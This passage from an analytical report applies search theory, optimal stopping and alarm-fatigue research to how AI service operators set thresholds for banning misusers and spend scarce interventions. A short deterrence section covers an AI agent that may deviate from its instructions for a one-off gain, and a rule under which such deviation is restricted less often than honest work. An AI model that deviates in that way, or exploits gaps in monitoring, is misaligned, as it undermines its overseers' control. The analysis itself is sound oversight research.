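With three or more cells, no threshold on the leading cell's probability is optimal. Atkinson and colleagues give pairs of states in which the searcher should do the opposite of what such a rule suggests:

| Tips right | a | ρ | Probability of each cell | Best decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.11 | 31.6%, 24.6%, 24.6%, 19.1% | Engage |
| 30% | 0.8 | 0.11 | 36.6%, 36.6%, 13.4%, 13.4% | Wait |
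| 42% | 0.5 | 1 | 55.6%, 38.4%, 6.0% | Engage |
| 42% | 0.5 | 1 | 51.2%, 24.4%, 24.4% | Wait |

In the first pair, the searcher should wait in the state with the higher top probability, because two cells are tied and another tip may separate them. The gap between the top two probabilities isn't a reliable guide either, because in the second pair the searcher should engage when the gap is 17 points and wait when it is 27. The ratio of the top two probabilities fails on the same pair.

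A simple approximation, which compares engaging now with engaging after exactly one more tip, often works well. Over 84,000 three-cell cases with ρ between 0.1 and 1, it came within 1% of the optimum on average. It does badly when attacks are slow and not very costly, because the benefit then comes from taking several more tips rather than one.

Looking only one tip ahead works badly in the two-cell example with ρ at 0.01. After the first tip, one more tip can't change the decision, because agreement strengthens the same choice and disagreement only produces a tie. The searcher therefore sees no reason to wait and acts on the first tip, at an expected cost of 0.307, compared with 0.117 for the best rule. The full calculation is also hardest when ρ is this low. An ordinary laptop can solve most problems with about 100 cells in less than a second if ρ is at least 0.1, but even ten cells can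 be too many when ρ is 0.01 or lower.

With a very large number of cells, the problem becomes simple again because wrong tips are scattered so widely that two of them almost never point to the same cell. A second tip for any cell is therefore practically conclusive. The searcher has three sensible plans: engage at random, engage after one tip, or wait until two tips agree. With equal costs and 70% reliable tips, waiting for agreement has a cost of 0.234 when ρ is 0.1 and 0.028 when ρ is 0.01, both well below the two-cell figures.

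More hiding places can therefore help the searcher, although the study finds the benefit is often small. If the attack is harmful and imminent, the searcher acts after at most one tip, and extra hiding places either make no difference or make a random guess less likely to be right.

### When a mistake alerts the target

Atkinson and colleagues also analyse a version in which the search continues after the searcher engages the wrong cell. The target either doesn't notice or sticks to his plan, and the searcher can rule out the empty cell. The penalty for error can differ between cells.

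If the searcher has decided to keep engaging cells without waiting for tips, it should divide the harm of wrongly engaging each cell by the probability that the target is there, then work from the lowest ratio to the highest. Suppose three accounts have a 50%, 30% and 20% chance of being the misuser, and wrongly banning them would do 100, 20 and 10 units of harm. The ratios are 200, 67 and 50, so the least suspicious account comes first. The expected harm from mistakes is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 30 = 18, compared with 54 if the searcher went from the most suspicious account to the least.

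An operator would struggle to justify banning a user who is probably innocent just because the ban would do him little harm. Putting that user first for the same reason is easier to defend when the action is a check that would clear him if he is innocent, such as a request for identification.

How long the operator should wait depends heavily on whether the misuser notices a wrong ban and reacts to it. Suppose one of two accounts is the misuser's, tips are 70% reliable, ρ is 0.01, and the report's usual figures apply: 1,000 units of harm from the misuse and 100 from wrongly banning a legitimate user. If the misuser doesn't react to a wrong ban, the operator can ban the other account next, so the mistake does only 100 units of harm and the operator should act on the first tip. If a wrong ban prompts the misuser to do 400 units of harm immediately, the mistake does 500 in total, and the operator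 should wait until one account leads by three tips. If the misuser can do the full 1,000 immediately, the operator should wait for a lead of four.

On most AI services, a misuser learns nothing when a stranger is banned. The alerted-target model is more realistic when one person or group runs several accounts, because losing one alerts whoever controls the rest. It also applies when the operator suspends the right account too late to stop a copy of the agent running elsewhere.

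### From cells and tips to accounts and flags

Atkinson and colleagues wrote about raids, not AI services, so the comparison below is an inference from their model.

| In the search model | On an AI service | Where the comparison is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Cell | Account, session or agent | One person may use several |
| Target | Misuser | There may be many, or none |
| Tip naming one cell | Flag on one account | A monitor can flag thousands of accounts at once |
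| Engagement | Ban, or disabling an agent | The banned person may return |
| Mature attack | Completed harm | Harm may come in stages, or have begun already |
| ρ | Rate of completed harm relative to the rate of new signals | The risk changes as the misuser makes progress |

The most serious difference is that the search model has exactly one target. Evidence that the target is not in one cell therefore raises the probability that it is in each of the others. If exactly one of two accounts is guilty and each has one tip against it, each has a 50% chance of being guilty. In the running example, two flagged accounts each have a 0.89% chance, and learning that one is guilty barely changes the probability for the other. An operator watching its whole service should judge accounts separately, using the earlier thresholds. The search model fits better once outside evidence has established that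 someone on a short list of suspects is a misuser.

A flag is also much weaker evidence than a tip. Someone who names one account in a million and is right 70% of the time has provided very strong evidence. The example's monitor flags 10,089 sessions in a million, and about 90 of those flags are correct. For the same reason, a second flag raises the posterior only to 44.8%, even if the errors are independent, while a second tip would be conclusive in the model with many cells. Real false alarms also tend to cluster on people such as security researchers, whereas the model spreads wrong tips evenly.

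An appendix to the paper deals with tips that aren't independent. In one version, each new tip has some chance of repeating the previous one. If that chance is one half in the two-cell example, a second agreeing tip raises the probability from 70% to 75%, rather than to the 84% it would reach if the tips were independent. In another version, an informant's mistakes tend to favor the cell the searcher already suspects. Human reviewers might make similar mistakes if they can see that a monitor has flagged the account, so an operator that wants independent evidence could hide the flag from them.

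The appendix also considers the case where there may be no target. The searcher can then close the investigation, but has no reason to unless each further tip involves some loss. Time without an attack gradually becomes evidence that nobody is planning one. The searcher should give up when the remaining expected harm is clearly less than the loss from getting another tip, unless engaging would cause an even smaller loss. In the running example, the expected harm after one flag is 8.9 units, so the operator should drop the case if the staff time and intrusion on the user's privacy from one more check would amount to a loss of over 9 units.

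Finally, the basic model assumes that an attack is equally likely in every minute, however long the target has been preparing. An operator can often tell from an agent's transcript how far the work has progressed. In the phishing example from the first section, the chance of harm before the next signal is much higher at message 60 than at message 14. A version of the model in which the risk of attack changes can account for this, but the operator would have to estimate the risk at each stage.

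### One hostile individual in a harmless crowd

A searcher can sometimes get better information by inspecting each target for longer. Gaver, Glazebrook and Jacobs, in *Search for a Malevolent Needle in a Benign Haystack*, model a patrol aircraft looking for one small boat that carries explosives among harmless vessels. The aircraft finds vessels one at a time and inspects each for a fixed period. The longer that period is, the more likely the aircraft is to classify the vessel correctly. If it classifies a vessel as hostile, it stops searching and follows the vessel until another craft takes over.

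A hurried inspection produces many false alarms, each of which ties up the aircraft. A slow one gives the hostile boat more time to reach a target. In the main example, an inspection is right half the time after 3 minutes and 90% of the time after 5. The attacker is also making a choice, because he can strike the first target he meets or hold out for a more valuable one. These are the results when both sides choose well:

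| Harmless vessels | Average time spent following each suspect | Boat stopped, if it meets a target every 10 hours | Boat stopped, if it meets a target every 40 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 minutes | 92% | 50% |
| 5 | 30 minutes | 88% | 42% |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 89% | 44% |
| 10 | 30 minutes | 84% | 38% |

When following a suspect takes 30 minutes instead of 6, the best inspection time with ten harmless vessels rises from just under 5 minutes to about 6 minutes. By the study's formula, this raises accuracy from about 88% to 95%. So an operator whose reviewers spend a long time on each false alarm should probably inspect more carefully before raising an alarm. Gaver and colleagues found that in their basic model, inspecting for too long did less damage than inspecting too briefly.

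Reducing the attacker's opportunities had a much larger effect than either. With ten harmless vessels and short follow-ups, the aircraft stopped 89% of attackers who rarely met a target and only 44% of those who met one often. For an AI agent, the equivalent might be a limit on how many strangers it can email or how many systems it can reach. Such limits don't require identifying the misuser, but they also restrict everyone else.

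The largest case in this model has only 20 harmless vessels, whereas the running example has 9,999 legitimate sessions for each misuse session. Gaver and colleagues assume that an earlier, perfect screening has cleared all other vessels. A misuse monitor could provide the first screening, but it would leave about 111 legitimate sessions for each real case and miss a tenth of the misuse. The aircraft also keeps no record of the vessels it has cleared, so it may inspect them again. An operator can keep records, but wrongly recording an account as safe could protect a misuser for a long time.

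### Moving targets and users who return

The models so far assume that evidence about a place stays valid. Zhang, Liang and Liu consider a target that moves around a grid to avoid several searchers, whose sensors can miss the target or report one that isn't there. Each search reduces the searchers' uncertainty on average, but each move by the target can increase it again. The researchers ask whether the searchers can be sure of eventually confirming where the target is.

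The searchers confirm a target only when they have strong evidence for one square and against every other. With the simulations' settings, that means a probability above about 92% for one square and below 8% for each of the rest. They may never reach that point, even with unlimited time. Zhang and colleagues prove that they will under certain conditions, most importantly that the chance of having the target within sensor range never falls below some fixed level. The proof also places limits on sensor accuracy, which become trivial when there are no false alarms.

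Three searchers looked for a target on a 10-by-10 grid, 100 times at each of three levels of sensor accuracy. They usually confirmed the target soonest with sensors that detected it 95% of the time and had 2% false alarms. With 80% detection and 10% false alarms, confirmation took longer and the times varied more. With 60% detection and 20% false alarms, the searchers never confirmed the target within the 300-step limit. In one run at the middle level, the square they rated most likely to hold the target was the correct one from about step 30, but they then lost the target and didn't confirm it until step 82.

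A user who abandons one account and opens another is also a moving target, and is harder to track than the simulated one. The simulated target can move only one square at a time, so the searcher can still use old evidence to estimate roughly where it is. A new account may have no visible connection to the old one, in which case the operator starts again from the base rate.

The earlier formula for the action threshold allowed for bans that prevent only part of the harm. A simple model of returning users gives an estimate of that part. Suppose a banned misuser comes back with probability r, and the operator catches each new account in time with probability s. The chance that he eventually does the harm anyway is

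r × (1 − s) / (1 − r × s)

If r is 80% and s is 81% (the detection rate for two independent flags), this chance is 43%, so a ban prevents 57% of the harm and the action threshold rises from 9.1% to 15%. If s is only 50%, a ban prevents a third of the harm and the threshold is 23%. The posterior after two independent flags exceeds the threshold in both cases.

If the misuser always returns, r is 1 and the formula gives 100% for any monitor that isn't perfect. Bans then only delay him, by about five extra accounts on average when s is 81%. The delay may still help, for instance if the operator learns to recognise him or each new account costs him money. These values of r are invented. An operator would need to estimate its own from linked accounts, which leave out people who return unrecognised.

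### Deterrence

A ban can also deter people who are never banned, if they expect to lose more from misuse than they would gain. Liu's *Blackwell Boundaries* (2026) includes a short calculation of this deterrent effect. Most of the paper studies mathematically when one monitoring system is at least as useful as another for every possible decision, and an appendix applies this to an AI agent that can follow its instructions or deviate for a one-off gain.

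In the calculation, each task produces one of two signals. The operator reviews a block of tasks and restricts the agent if a particular signal appears at least once. The agent doesn't benefit from deviating if the gain is smaller than its loss from being restricted, multiplied by the probability of restriction and discounted because the restriction comes later. The probabilities are illustrative, not based on data.

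Liu says that the second signal triggers the restriction, but the formulas match a rule based on the first. They also leave out how often the rule would restrict an honest agent. The paper's own probabilities give these figures for the rule that matches the formulas:

| Tasks in a block | Honest agent restricted | First kind of deviation restricted | Second kind of deviation restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
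| 1 | 50% | 40% | 73% |
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 93% |
| 5 | 97% | 92% | 99.9% |

An agent that deviates in the first way is less likely to be restricted than an honest one, so this rule encourages that deviation however severe the penalty. Longer blocks don't help because they make restriction more likely for everyone, and an agent that expects to lose its access anyway has little reason to behave. Using the other signal shifts the problem to the second kind of deviation.

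Deterrence therefore depends on the difference between the chance of a ban for misuse and the chance of one for legitimate use. In the running example, if the operator bans after one flag, the difference is 90% − 1% = 89 percentage points. If the misuser keeps what he gained, the ban deters him when his loss from it is at least 1.12 times that gain. Requiring two independent flags reduces the difference to 81 points and raises the required loss to 1.23 times the gain. This weakens deterrence very little, and the operator wrongly bans a hundredth as many legitimate users.

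That comparison assumes that losing the account hurts. Someone who can open another in a few minutes loses almost nothing, and no realistic detection rate will deter him if he expects to gain much more than he loses. The same ban can be a serious loss to a legitimate customer with years of work in the account. An operator that relies on deterrence would need to make returning harder, for example by verifying identities, which also burdens every honest user it checks.

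## How should a limited number of interventions be spent?

Engineers have calculated how often false alarms use up a weapon's only attack before it finds the real target. The same reasoning shows how an operator with a few interventions should change the threshold for acting as those interventions run out.

### One intervention

*Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions* (Kish, Jacques and Pachter, 2005) analyses a small unmanned aircraft that flies once over an area, looking for a target among objects that resemble it. The aircraft attacks the first object its sensor classifies as the target, and destroys itself in the attack. *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic* (Rosario, 2007) traces this line of work to a 1998 paper by David Jacques and Robert Leblanc, who objected that a weapon's usual kill probability leaves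 out the difficulty of finding the right target over tens of square kilometres. Similarly, a misuse monitor's detection rate doesn't show whether the operator will still be able to act when the correct flag arrives.

Suppose the search runs from time 0 to time 1, and the target is equally likely to turn up at any moment. False alarms arrive at random, and m is the number expected over the whole search. The chance that none has arrived by time t is e^(−mt), and only then does the searcher still have its one intervention. If the sensor recognises the target with probability d, averaging over all the times at which the target might turn up gives

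P(success) = d × (1 − e^(−m)) / m

The fraction on the right is the chance that the intervention is still available when the target appears. It is close to 1 when m is small and close to 1/m when m is large.

In the running example, a batch of 10,000 sessions contains one misuse session and produces about 100 false alarms on average. An operator that can suspend only one account per batch, and suspends the first one flagged, catches the misuser 0.9% of the time. Waiting for two independent flags on the same session reduces false alarms to an average of one per batch and raises the chance of catching the misuser to 51%. Requiring three flags raises that chance to 73%, even though 27% of misuse sessions never receive three.

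Kish and colleagues give an example in which the munition is expected to fly over 25 false targets. At a more sensitive setting, it recognises the real target more often but also mistakes more false targets for it. At the best fixed setting, it recognises the real target 72.3% of the time. With that setting, it attacks the real target in 53.5% of flights, a false target in 31.8%, and nothing in 14.7%. At the most sensitive setting, it would attack the first object it met, which would be the real target only 4% of the time.

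A slightly stricter setting avoids many of the mistakes. Limiting false-target attacks to at most 20% of flights lowers the chance of hitting the real target only to 48.3%. The stricter setting is better if a mistaken attack does at least 0.44 times as much harm as a correct one does good.

### Several interventions

With K interventions, the searcher succeeds if it has met fewer than K false alarms when the target appears, and then recognises the target. If N is the number of false alarms in the whole search, the formula becomes

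P(success) = (d / m) × [P(N ≥ 1) + P(N ≥ 2) + … + P(N ≥ K)]

Consider two monitors. The sensitive one detects 90% of misuse and raises three false alarms on average over the search. The strict one detects 60% and raises half a false alarm. With one intervention, their chances of success are

sensitive: 0.9 × (1 − e^(−3)) / 3 = 0.9 × 0.317 = 29%

strict: 0.6 × (1 − e^(−0.5)) / 0.5 = 0.6 × 0.787 = 47%

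With three interventions, they are

sensitive: 0.9 × (0.950 + 0.801 + 0.577) / 3 = 0.9 × 0.776 = 70%

strict: 0.6 × (0.393 + 0.090 + 0.014) / 0.5 = 0.6 × 0.996 = 60%

| Interventions available | Sensitive monitor succeeds | Strict monitor succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 47% |
| 2 | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 70% | 60% |
| 4 | 80% | 60% |
| No limit | 90% | 60% |

Which monitor is better depends on how many interventions are allowed. The strict one gains almost nothing from a third intervention because it rarely uses up the first two, whereas the sensitive one usually needs the extra chances. The ranking also reverses in the running example. With three suspensions per batch, requiring two flags catches the misuser 79% of the time, compared with 73% when three flags are required.

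These percentages don't include the harm to legitimate users. An operator that acts on flags until its three interventions run out wrongly acts against an average of 2.0 legitimate users with the sensitive monitor and 0.5 with the strict one. At the report's usual values of 1,000 units gained for preventing misuse and 100 lost for a mistake, the sensitive monitor's extra successes add about 101 units and its extra mistakes subtract about 152, so the strict monitor is still better overall. The sensitive monitor becomes better at four interventions, and then only by 558 units to 550.

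### When a limit on mistakes matters more than supply

*Establishment of a System Operating Characteristic for Autonomous Wide Area Search Vehicles* (Kish, 2005) extends the model to aircraft with several warheads. In this model, an aircraft with unlimited warheads and no limit on mistakes should attack every object it meets. Kish calls this impractical. The result follows from counting successes without penalizing mistakes.

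Whether extra warheads help depends on how much risk of a mistake the planner accepts. In the example with 25 false targets, suppose the planner allows at most a 20% chance of attacking any false target. By Kish's formula, an aircraft with unlimited warheads then hits the target 47% of the time, slightly less often than the single-use munition. Unlike the munition, the aircraft can still attack a false target after hitting the real one, so it needs a stricter setting to stay within the same limit. If the planner allows a 50% chance of a mistake, unlimited warheads raise the success rate to 74%, compared with 53.5% for one warhead at a fixed setting. Kish found that, for most limits, having more than six warheads made little difference.

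An operator that will tolerate very few wrongful suspensions may therefore gain little from being able to make more suspensions. A more accurate monitor would help it more.

Kish also considers an area where false targets are denser in some places than in others. The best plan uses a stricter setting where they are denser. For a misuse monitor, this suggests a stricter threshold for groups of users whose legitimate work often triggers false alarms, such as security researchers. But a misuser who can pass for one of them is then more likely to escape.

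### The value of an unused intervention

The earlier action threshold of 9.1% assumed that acting now would not prevent the operator from acting later. If interventions are scarce, using one also gives up whatever good it could have done later. Let R be the expected value of keeping it. Acting now is better when

p × L − (1 − p) × C > R

which gives

p > (C + R) / (C + L)

When R is zero, this is the original threshold. The operator can calculate R by working backwards from the end of the period.

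Suppose that each hour there is a 20% chance of a session with three independent flags, a 30% chance of one with exactly two, and a 50% chance of nothing worth acting on. Suppose also that the posterior probability of misuse is 98.6% with three flags and 44.8% with two. After allowing for the chance of a mistake, acting is then worth about 985 units with three flags and 392 with two. The operator has to decide on each session as it comes, because the harm will be done if the operator waits.

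With one intervention left and one more hour to come, R is 0.2 × 985 + 0.3 × 392 = 315, and the threshold is 415 / 1,100 = 38%. The operator should act on a two-flag session now. With two more hours to come, R is 472 and the threshold is 52%, so it should let the two-flag session go and save the intervention. The table shows how the threshold varies:

| Hours still to come | 1 intervention left | 2 left | 3 left |
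|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 9% | 9% |
| 1 | 38% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 52% | 23% | 9% |
| 4 | 69% | 43% | 26% |
| 8 | 86% | 64% | 48% |

The threshold rises as the operator uses up its interventions and falls as the period runs out. With four hours left, a two-flag session is well above the threshold if the operator has three interventions left, but well below it if only one remains.

Saving an intervention can also be a mistake. In this example, there is a 17% chance that no three-flag session arrives in eight hours. The operator also has to rely on a rough forecast of how often strong cases will arrive. If the forecast is too high, the operator will let misuse continue and finish the period with unused interventions.

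Kish and colleagues found the same effect of time when they let the munition's setting vary during the flight. The best setting starts strict and loosens steadily, because a munition that attacks a false target late in the flight loses only a short remaining search. If there is no limit on mistakes, the munition ends up attacking anything it meets. But varying the setting improved the chance of hitting the target by at most 3.4% over the best fixed setting, and they doubt that this always justifies the added complexity.

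An operator's threshold for suspending a user should fall as time runs out, but not as far as the munition's. It stops at 9.1% when no time is left, because a wrongful suspension harms a legitimate user just as much in the last minute as in the first.

### Multiple stopping in network defence

The models above treat each intervention as a separate attempt to catch somebody, but sometimes an operator needs several to stop one attacker. Hammar and Stadler studied this case for a company defending its computer network. Their *Learning Intrusion Prevention Policies through Optimal Stopping* (2021) allowed the defender only one action, blocking the gateway that connects the network to the outside world. *Intrusion Prevention through Optimal Stopping* (2021) extended this to L actions, called stops, which the defender takes in a fixed order. The process ends when the defender takes the last stop.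 *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) uses the same framework.

The model has four main parts:

- The state is whether an intrusion is under way. One begins with a 1% chance at each time step, and the defender can't observe this directly.
- The belief is the posterior probability of an intrusion, given the security alerts and login attempts so far. The defender updates it after each step, as in the quickest-detection methods described earlier.
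- The number of stops left starts at L and falls by one each time the defender acts.
- The reward is 1 for each step on which the defender keeps the service running without interruption. During an intrusion, the defender also loses 10/L for each step on which it doesn't act. A stop during an intrusion earns a reward that is larger when fewer stops are left, reaching 12.5 for the last one.

At each step, the defender compares acting now, which leaves one fewer intervention, with waiting, which leaves the same number. Hammar and Stadler prove that if acting is best at a given belief about an intrusion when few interventions are left, it is also best at that belief when more are left. If, roughly, heavier alert traffic is always stronger evidence of an intrusion, the best policy is a set of belief thresholds, one for each number of interventions left, and the threshold never falls as the defender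 uses them up.

This resembles the rising thresholds in the table above, but here the defender needs to be surer of the last stop largely because it is more severe, not because the defender is saving it for a better target. If the defender takes any other stop too early, it loses one step of normal service, worth 1 unit. The last stop shuts the service down. If no intrusion is under way, the next would start about 100 steps later on average, so a mistaken last stop loses roughly 100 units of service.

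A mistaken early stop isn't wasted in the model either, because it still counts towards the L stops even if the attacker hasn't arrived. This assumption is doubtful for some real actions, since cancelling stolen login credentials on Monday does nothing about credentials stolen on Tuesday. The theorem is therefore good support for requiring more certainty before a final shutdown, but weak support for saving the last of several identical bans. The calculation of R applies more directly to the bans.

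### Hammar and Stadler's test

Hammar and Stadler built a working copy of a company network with 31 components, simulated customers and an intrusion detection system. The defender could intervene three times. The first intervention cancelled all user certificates, which recovered any accounts the attacker had taken over. The second blocked internet addresses that the detection system had flagged, and the third blocked all incoming traffic.

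They tested three kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Main methods | Stops needed |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | Noisy network scans and password guessing | 1 |
| Experienced | Quieter scans, password guessing and software flaws | 2 |
| Expert | Quieter scans and software flaws only | 3 |

The researchers recorded alerts and login attempts over 21,000 steps of 30 seconds each, about 175 hours. These records let them easily simulate many more attacks. An algorithm called T-SPSA then learned the thresholds by trial and error. It shifts all the thresholds slightly in a random direction, runs one simulated attack with that shift and one with the opposite shift, and moves the thresholds towards whichever setting earned a higher reward. Finally, the researchers ran the learned policies on the copied network.

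Hammar and Stadler report that the learned thresholds were close to optimal and that T-SPSA outperformed the leading alternative algorithms on this problem. Searching only for thresholds helped because the algorithm had to learn at most three numbers instead of a decision for every possible history.

In the recordings, the novice's attacks produced clearly more alerts than normal traffic did, but the alerts from the experienced and expert attackers mostly overlapped with normal traffic. The defender therefore had the weakest evidence against the expert, the only attacker it couldn't stop without shutting off all outside access. A misuse monitor may face the same problem if capable misusers are both the most dangerous and the hardest to detect.

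The simulated attackers followed a fixed script once they had started. A real intruder who noticed the first intervention might speed up or hide, and thresholds learned from scripted attacks could then be wrong.

### Acting, looking and acting again

An operator can save scarce interventions by checking whether each one worked before using another. *Shoot-Look-Shoot* (Glazebrook and Washburn, 2004) reviews the military version of this problem. If each shot destroys a target 90% of the time, two shots destroy it 99% of the time. A gunner who fires once, looks, and fires again only if the target survived also succeeds 99% of the time, but uses 1.1 shots on average instead of 2.

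For an AI service, the equivalent might be to suspend one account in a phishing campaign and see whether the emails stop before suspending a second. But harm can continue in the meantime. Suppose each intervention works 90% of the time, and an attack that survives the first has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm before the operator checks. Compared with suspending both accounts at once, checking first adds about 4.5 units of expected harm and saves about 0.9 interventions. It is worthwhile if avoiding an intervention is worth more than about 5 units of harm, counting the harm the intervention may do to a legitimate user.

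Glazebrook and Washburn prove that the gunner doesn't need to plan ahead if all shots are identical, all targets are equally valuable, and reports about them are equally reliable. Always firing at the target most likely to be still active then destroys the most targets on average, even when the reports contain errors. An operator with a fixed list of suspects and a few identical interventions could similarly start with the suspect most likely to be misusing the AI. However, the theorem doesn't cover suspects who arrive later, and it assumes that firing at a harmless target only wastes a shot.

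Planning matters more when interventions differ. In one of their examples, there are two shots and two targets. The stronger shot always destroys target A and destroys target B 90% of the time. The weaker shot destroys A 90% of the time and can't harm B. A gunner who takes the best immediate shot fires the stronger one at A and destroys only one target, because the weaker one is useless against B. Firing the weaker shot at A first, then the stronger one at A if it survived or at B if it didn't, destroys 1.81 targets on average. An operator might likewise send routine cases to an automated identity check and keep its expert reviewers, who can handle any case, for those the check can't resolve.

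The earlier ratio rule for ordering suspects also works for ordering responses, if the operator is willing to keep trying them until one works. The operator divides each response's cost by its chance of success and starts with the lowest ratio. For example, an identity check that costs 5 units and stops a misuser 40% of the time has a ratio of 12.5, while a suspension that costs 100 units and works 90% of the time has a ratio of 111. Starting with the check costs 5 + 0.6 × 100 = 65 units on average, while starting with the suspension costs 100 + 0.1 × 5 = 100.5. Both orders stop the misuser 94% of the time if the two responses work independently and the delay does no harm.

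A higher probability doesn't always justify stronger action. Glazebrook and Washburn give an example with two kinds of shot, where looking also uses resources. Below a 23% chance that the target is active, the gunner should do nothing. Between 23% and 26%, the gunner should fire one shot of the kind that uses fewer resources, then stop. Just above 26%, the gunner should look before deciding. If the target is certain to be active, the gunner should fire without looking, because looking would add no information. An operator with several possible responses may therefore need to calculate the best one at each probability instead of assuming that responses should become more severe as the probability rises.

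The gunner may not know how many shots it has. Suppose there is a 10% chance after each shot that it was the last, and any shot destroys an active target half the time. One target is worth 1 and is certainly active, and the other is worth 4 but has only a 20% chance of being active. Firing at the first has a higher expected immediate gain, 0.5 against 0.4, but the best plan starts with the second because the gunner learns the result of each shot and can keep firing at the valuable target if it proves to be active. This plan would be harsh if the shot were a ban on a user who was probably innocent. It is more reasonable for reviewers deciding which cases to investigate, because a serious case that is probably a false alarm may still deserve attention before a trivial one that is almost certainly real.

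### Which limits are real

Applying these models to AI services is an inference, because their authors wrote about weapons and computer networks. The comparison depends on whether an intervention uses up something that the operator can't quickly replace:

| Response or resource | Does it resemble a fixed stock? | What a false alarm uses up |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer hours | Yes, until the next shift | The time needed to review one case |
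| Switch to a backup system | Yes, if there is only one | The backup, until the original is working again |
| Service shutdown that a contract or manager permits once | Yes | The whole allowance |
| Surprise against a group that runs several accounts | Yes, once per group | The chance to act before they know |
| Automated account ban | Usually not | Almost nothing for the operator, but possibly a lot for the user |
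| Refusal or added instruction | No | Almost nothing |

Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026 amount to about 63,000 a day, so bans were hardly scarce. The 398,000 appeals come to about 2,200 a day, and each may need some of a person's time. When an intervention is easy to repeat, R is close to zero and the operator can return to the 9.1% threshold. The operator shouldn't hold back a justified ban to save it for later, or treat bans as harmless because it can issue many of them.

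False alarms can quickly use up limited reviewer time. Suppose each review takes ten minutes. In the running example of a million sessions, reviewing every session with one flag would take about 1,680 hours, or nearly 19 hours for each misuser found. Reviewing only sessions with two independent flags would take about 30 hours, or 22 minutes for each misuser found.

With only 100 hours, the team can review 600 cases. If it reviews flagged sessions in order of arrival, it would find about five misusers. If it first runs the second monitor on the flagged sessions and starts with those that both monitors flagged, it would find about 81 and have most of its time left. This assumes that the cases can wait while the team sorts them. The one-warhead munition must strike or pass over each object as it reaches it, and an operator must likewise decide each case as it arrives when the harm is only minutes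 away.

### When capacity comes back

Most limits on how often an operator can intervene are temporary. Reviewers start a new shift, engineers repair a backup, and a manager may allow one shutdown per quarter. This favours the more sensitive monitor, because an operator who uses up an intervention on a false alarm will be able to act again later.

Return to the monitors that detect 90% and 60% of misuse, and suppose the operator gets a fresh intervention at regular points in the search but can't carry an unused one forward:

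| Supply of interventions | Sensitive monitor succeeds | Strict monitor succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One for the whole search | 29% | 47% |
| One for each half | 47% | 53% |
| One for each third | 57% | 55% |
| Three available from the start | 70% | 60% |

With one intervention for each third of the search, the sensitive monitor does slightly better. It still does much worse than when all three are available from the start, because two false alarms in the same third can leave the operator unable to act while a later third's intervention goes unused. An operator that can choose should therefore let its teams share interventions and carry over unused ones, instead of giving each shift a separate allowance.

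Capacity can also return a set time after each use, like a team that is busy until it has cleared a false alarm. If that takes a fraction s of the search, and the team can't queue the alarms it misses in the meantime, the long-run chance of success is

d / (1 + m × s)

The two monitors catch the same number of misusers when s = 0.22. If the search lasts a day, the sensitive monitor catches more than the strict one only if the team recovers in less than about 5 hours 20 minutes. Counting each mistaken intervention as 100 units of harm reduces that limit to less than an hour. Faster recovery lets the operator act on more flags, both true and false.

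Replenishment also changes the thresholds in the earlier table, because only the hours until the next supply arrives matter. An operator with one intervention left needs a posterior of 38% to act if the new supply is due in an hour, compared with 86% if it is eight hours away. The threshold falls back towards 9.1% at the end of every period if unused interventions expire, but stays higher if they carry over, because keeping one still has value.

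When the supply of interventions is large and regular, the operator doesn't need to track every one that remains. Glazebrook and Washburn describe a method that gives each scarce resource a price and then treats each target separately. An operator would use that price as R in the threshold formula, raising it when cases use capacity faster than it arrives and lowering it when capacity goes unused. For example, a price of 300 units gives a fixed threshold of 400 / 1,100, or 36%.

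This method keeps within the limit only on average, so it suits large services best. If an operator acts on an average of 181 sessions per million, as it does with two independent flags, the number typically varies by about 13, or 7%. Over 100 million sessions, it varies by less than 1%. Those figures assume that cases arrive independently, but a coordinated attack can produce hundreds at once. The method doesn't reserve capacity for such an attack, so an operator that expects one has to set some aside. An operator also can't rely on an average when it may order a shutdown only once.

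## How do false alarms weaken the people and authority behind an intervention?

False alarms can do damage that is harder to count than reviewers' hours or backup systems. Reviewers may stop taking flags seriously, customers may leave or hide legitimate work, and a manager who has faced consequences for one mistaken shutdown may hesitate over the next. In the earlier threshold formula, these losses belong in R, the value of still being able to act later. There is good evidence on how false alarms affect reviewers, but much less on how they affect customers and managers.

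### Reviewers who see mostly false alarms

People respond less to alarms that are often false. Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, and in hospitals it's called alert fatigue. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*, gave students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. For about nine in ten students, the share of alarms they responded to roughly matched the share that were true. Someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones and responds to only a quarter of them will miss about three quarters of the real emergencies.

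Field studies in hospitals also suggest that frequent false alarms slow people's responses. Bonafide and colleagues (2015), in *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital*, filmed 36 nurses at work. Depending on the unit, 87% to 99% of the alarms needed no action. Nurses responded more slowly when they had heard more of these alarms in the previous two hours. The study was observational, so something else about those hours may explain part of the delay.

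Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) examined the records of 112 primary care clinicians in *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue in a Clinical Decision Support System*. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received in the same visit, and they accepted fewer when more of them were repeats. But acceptance of a newly introduced reminder didn't fall over time, and a heavy workload alone had no clear effect. For a misuse monitor, this suggests that flagging the same session repeatedly may do more damage than flagging many different ones.

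*False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009), a large field study, found no cry-wolf effect in 495 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false warnings left more warnings unanswered, but there was no sign that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often redirected the aircraft before the warning sounded. Controllers watch the traffic themselves, so they don't depend on the alarm to find danger, whereas a reviewer who sees a session only because a monitor flagged it does.

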